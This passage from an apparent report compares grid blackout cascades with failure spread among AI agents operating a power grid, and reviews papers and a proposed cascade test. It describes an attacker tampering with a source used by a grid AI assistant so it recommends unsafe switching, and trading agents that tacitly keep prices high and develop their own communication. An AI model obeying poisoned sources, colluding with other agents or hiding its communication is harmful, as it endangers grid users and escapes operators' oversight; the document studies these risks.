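Utilities have decades of data on how often lines and generators fail. There is almost no such data for AI operators, and running many of them at once can make a short record look longer than it is. If forty operators work for a year without a failure, and each fails independently, the record is compatible at 95% confidence with up to three failures a year among them. If they share one model, the record covers only one year of that model's operation, so it is also compatible with up to three faults a year that each disable all forty. Even this evidence may become obsolete when the model is updated.

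Long records can mislead too. Losses from frozen instruments had been falling in Texas before 2021, and planning studies did not predict that data centres in Virginia would disconnect together. A hidden relay fault does not show up in the statistics until something triggers it. Grid data are therefore much more informative about ordinary failures than about the rare combinations that cause large blackouts.

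AI operators can at least build a record of routine work quickly. The invented utility's agents handle 280 jobs an hour, or about 2.5 million a year. If one job in 100,000 went wrong, the utility would see about 25 errors a year, enough to estimate the error rate roughly. It might see only one or two severe storms that year, so it would still need simulated emergencies.

### What recent papers take from grid cascades

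Researchers who study interacting AI systems often cite blackouts as a precedent. Xing and Lin begin their discussion of cascading failures with power grids, then argue that AI systems are becoming more vulnerable to such failures. They divide an AI system into eleven layers, from hardware to agents, and expect failures to spread upwards more often than downwards, because each layer depends on those beneath it. This is plausible and consistent with the DynamoDB outage. But the chapter proposes problems for future research, such as how to map the dependencies between layers, and does not measure how often such failures spread.

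Thapa and colleagues give an illustrative scenario in which an attacker tampers with one of the sources used by a grid operator's AI assistant, and the assistant then recommends an unsafe switching action. A tired human operator accepts the advice, and other tools reuse the same false information. They sort the existing literature using fifty questions about how risks arise and spread, which helps find gaps in a utility's plans but cannot show how likely the scenario is.

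Another grid example is the smart-grid scenario in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS. The scenario includes four kinds of unplanned group behaviour. Three concern the electricity market: trading agents that follow one another, agents that keep prices high without explicitly agreeing to, and chaotic prices caused by different kinds of agent. In the fourth, agents develop their own form of communication. These are real concerns, but none of them works like the 2003 cascade, in which power from each failed line overloaded the next.

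Darius and colleagues also argue that systemic risks depend on their domain, which is a good reason for caution about such comparisons. They think the way a financial system collapses probably has no exact counterpart elsewhere, and suggest that pandemics and computer viruses may be a rare pair with the same structure. A false instruction that passes from agent to agent resembles a virus more than an overloaded line, because the sender keeps its copy. An overload moves a limited amount of power, so shedding enough load removes it, but cutting the workload of agents that share a false instruction would leave the instruction in place.

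These papers are weak evidence that AI operators will cause cascades, because they rely on scenarios, classifications and the known behaviour of other systems. Darius and colleagues also review experiments by other researchers, but their own grid scenario is not an experiment. The papers are useful because they identify mechanisms that someone could test.

Such a test could borrow a measure from the study of cascades, the average number *r* of further failures that each failure causes. If *r* stays constant and below 1, one initial failure leads on average to a total of

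$$1+r+r^2+\cdots=\frac{1}{1-r}$$

failures. An *r* of 0.5 gives two failures in all, and an *r* of 0.9 gives ten. Researchers could connect ten agents to one simulated grid, give one of them a false reading and count how many go on to make unsafe changes. They would then repeat the test with each agent on its own copy of the grid and no messages between them. Any extra failures in the connected runs would have spread from agent to agent. To look for a common cause, they would give all ten separated agents the same false reading and see how many failed.
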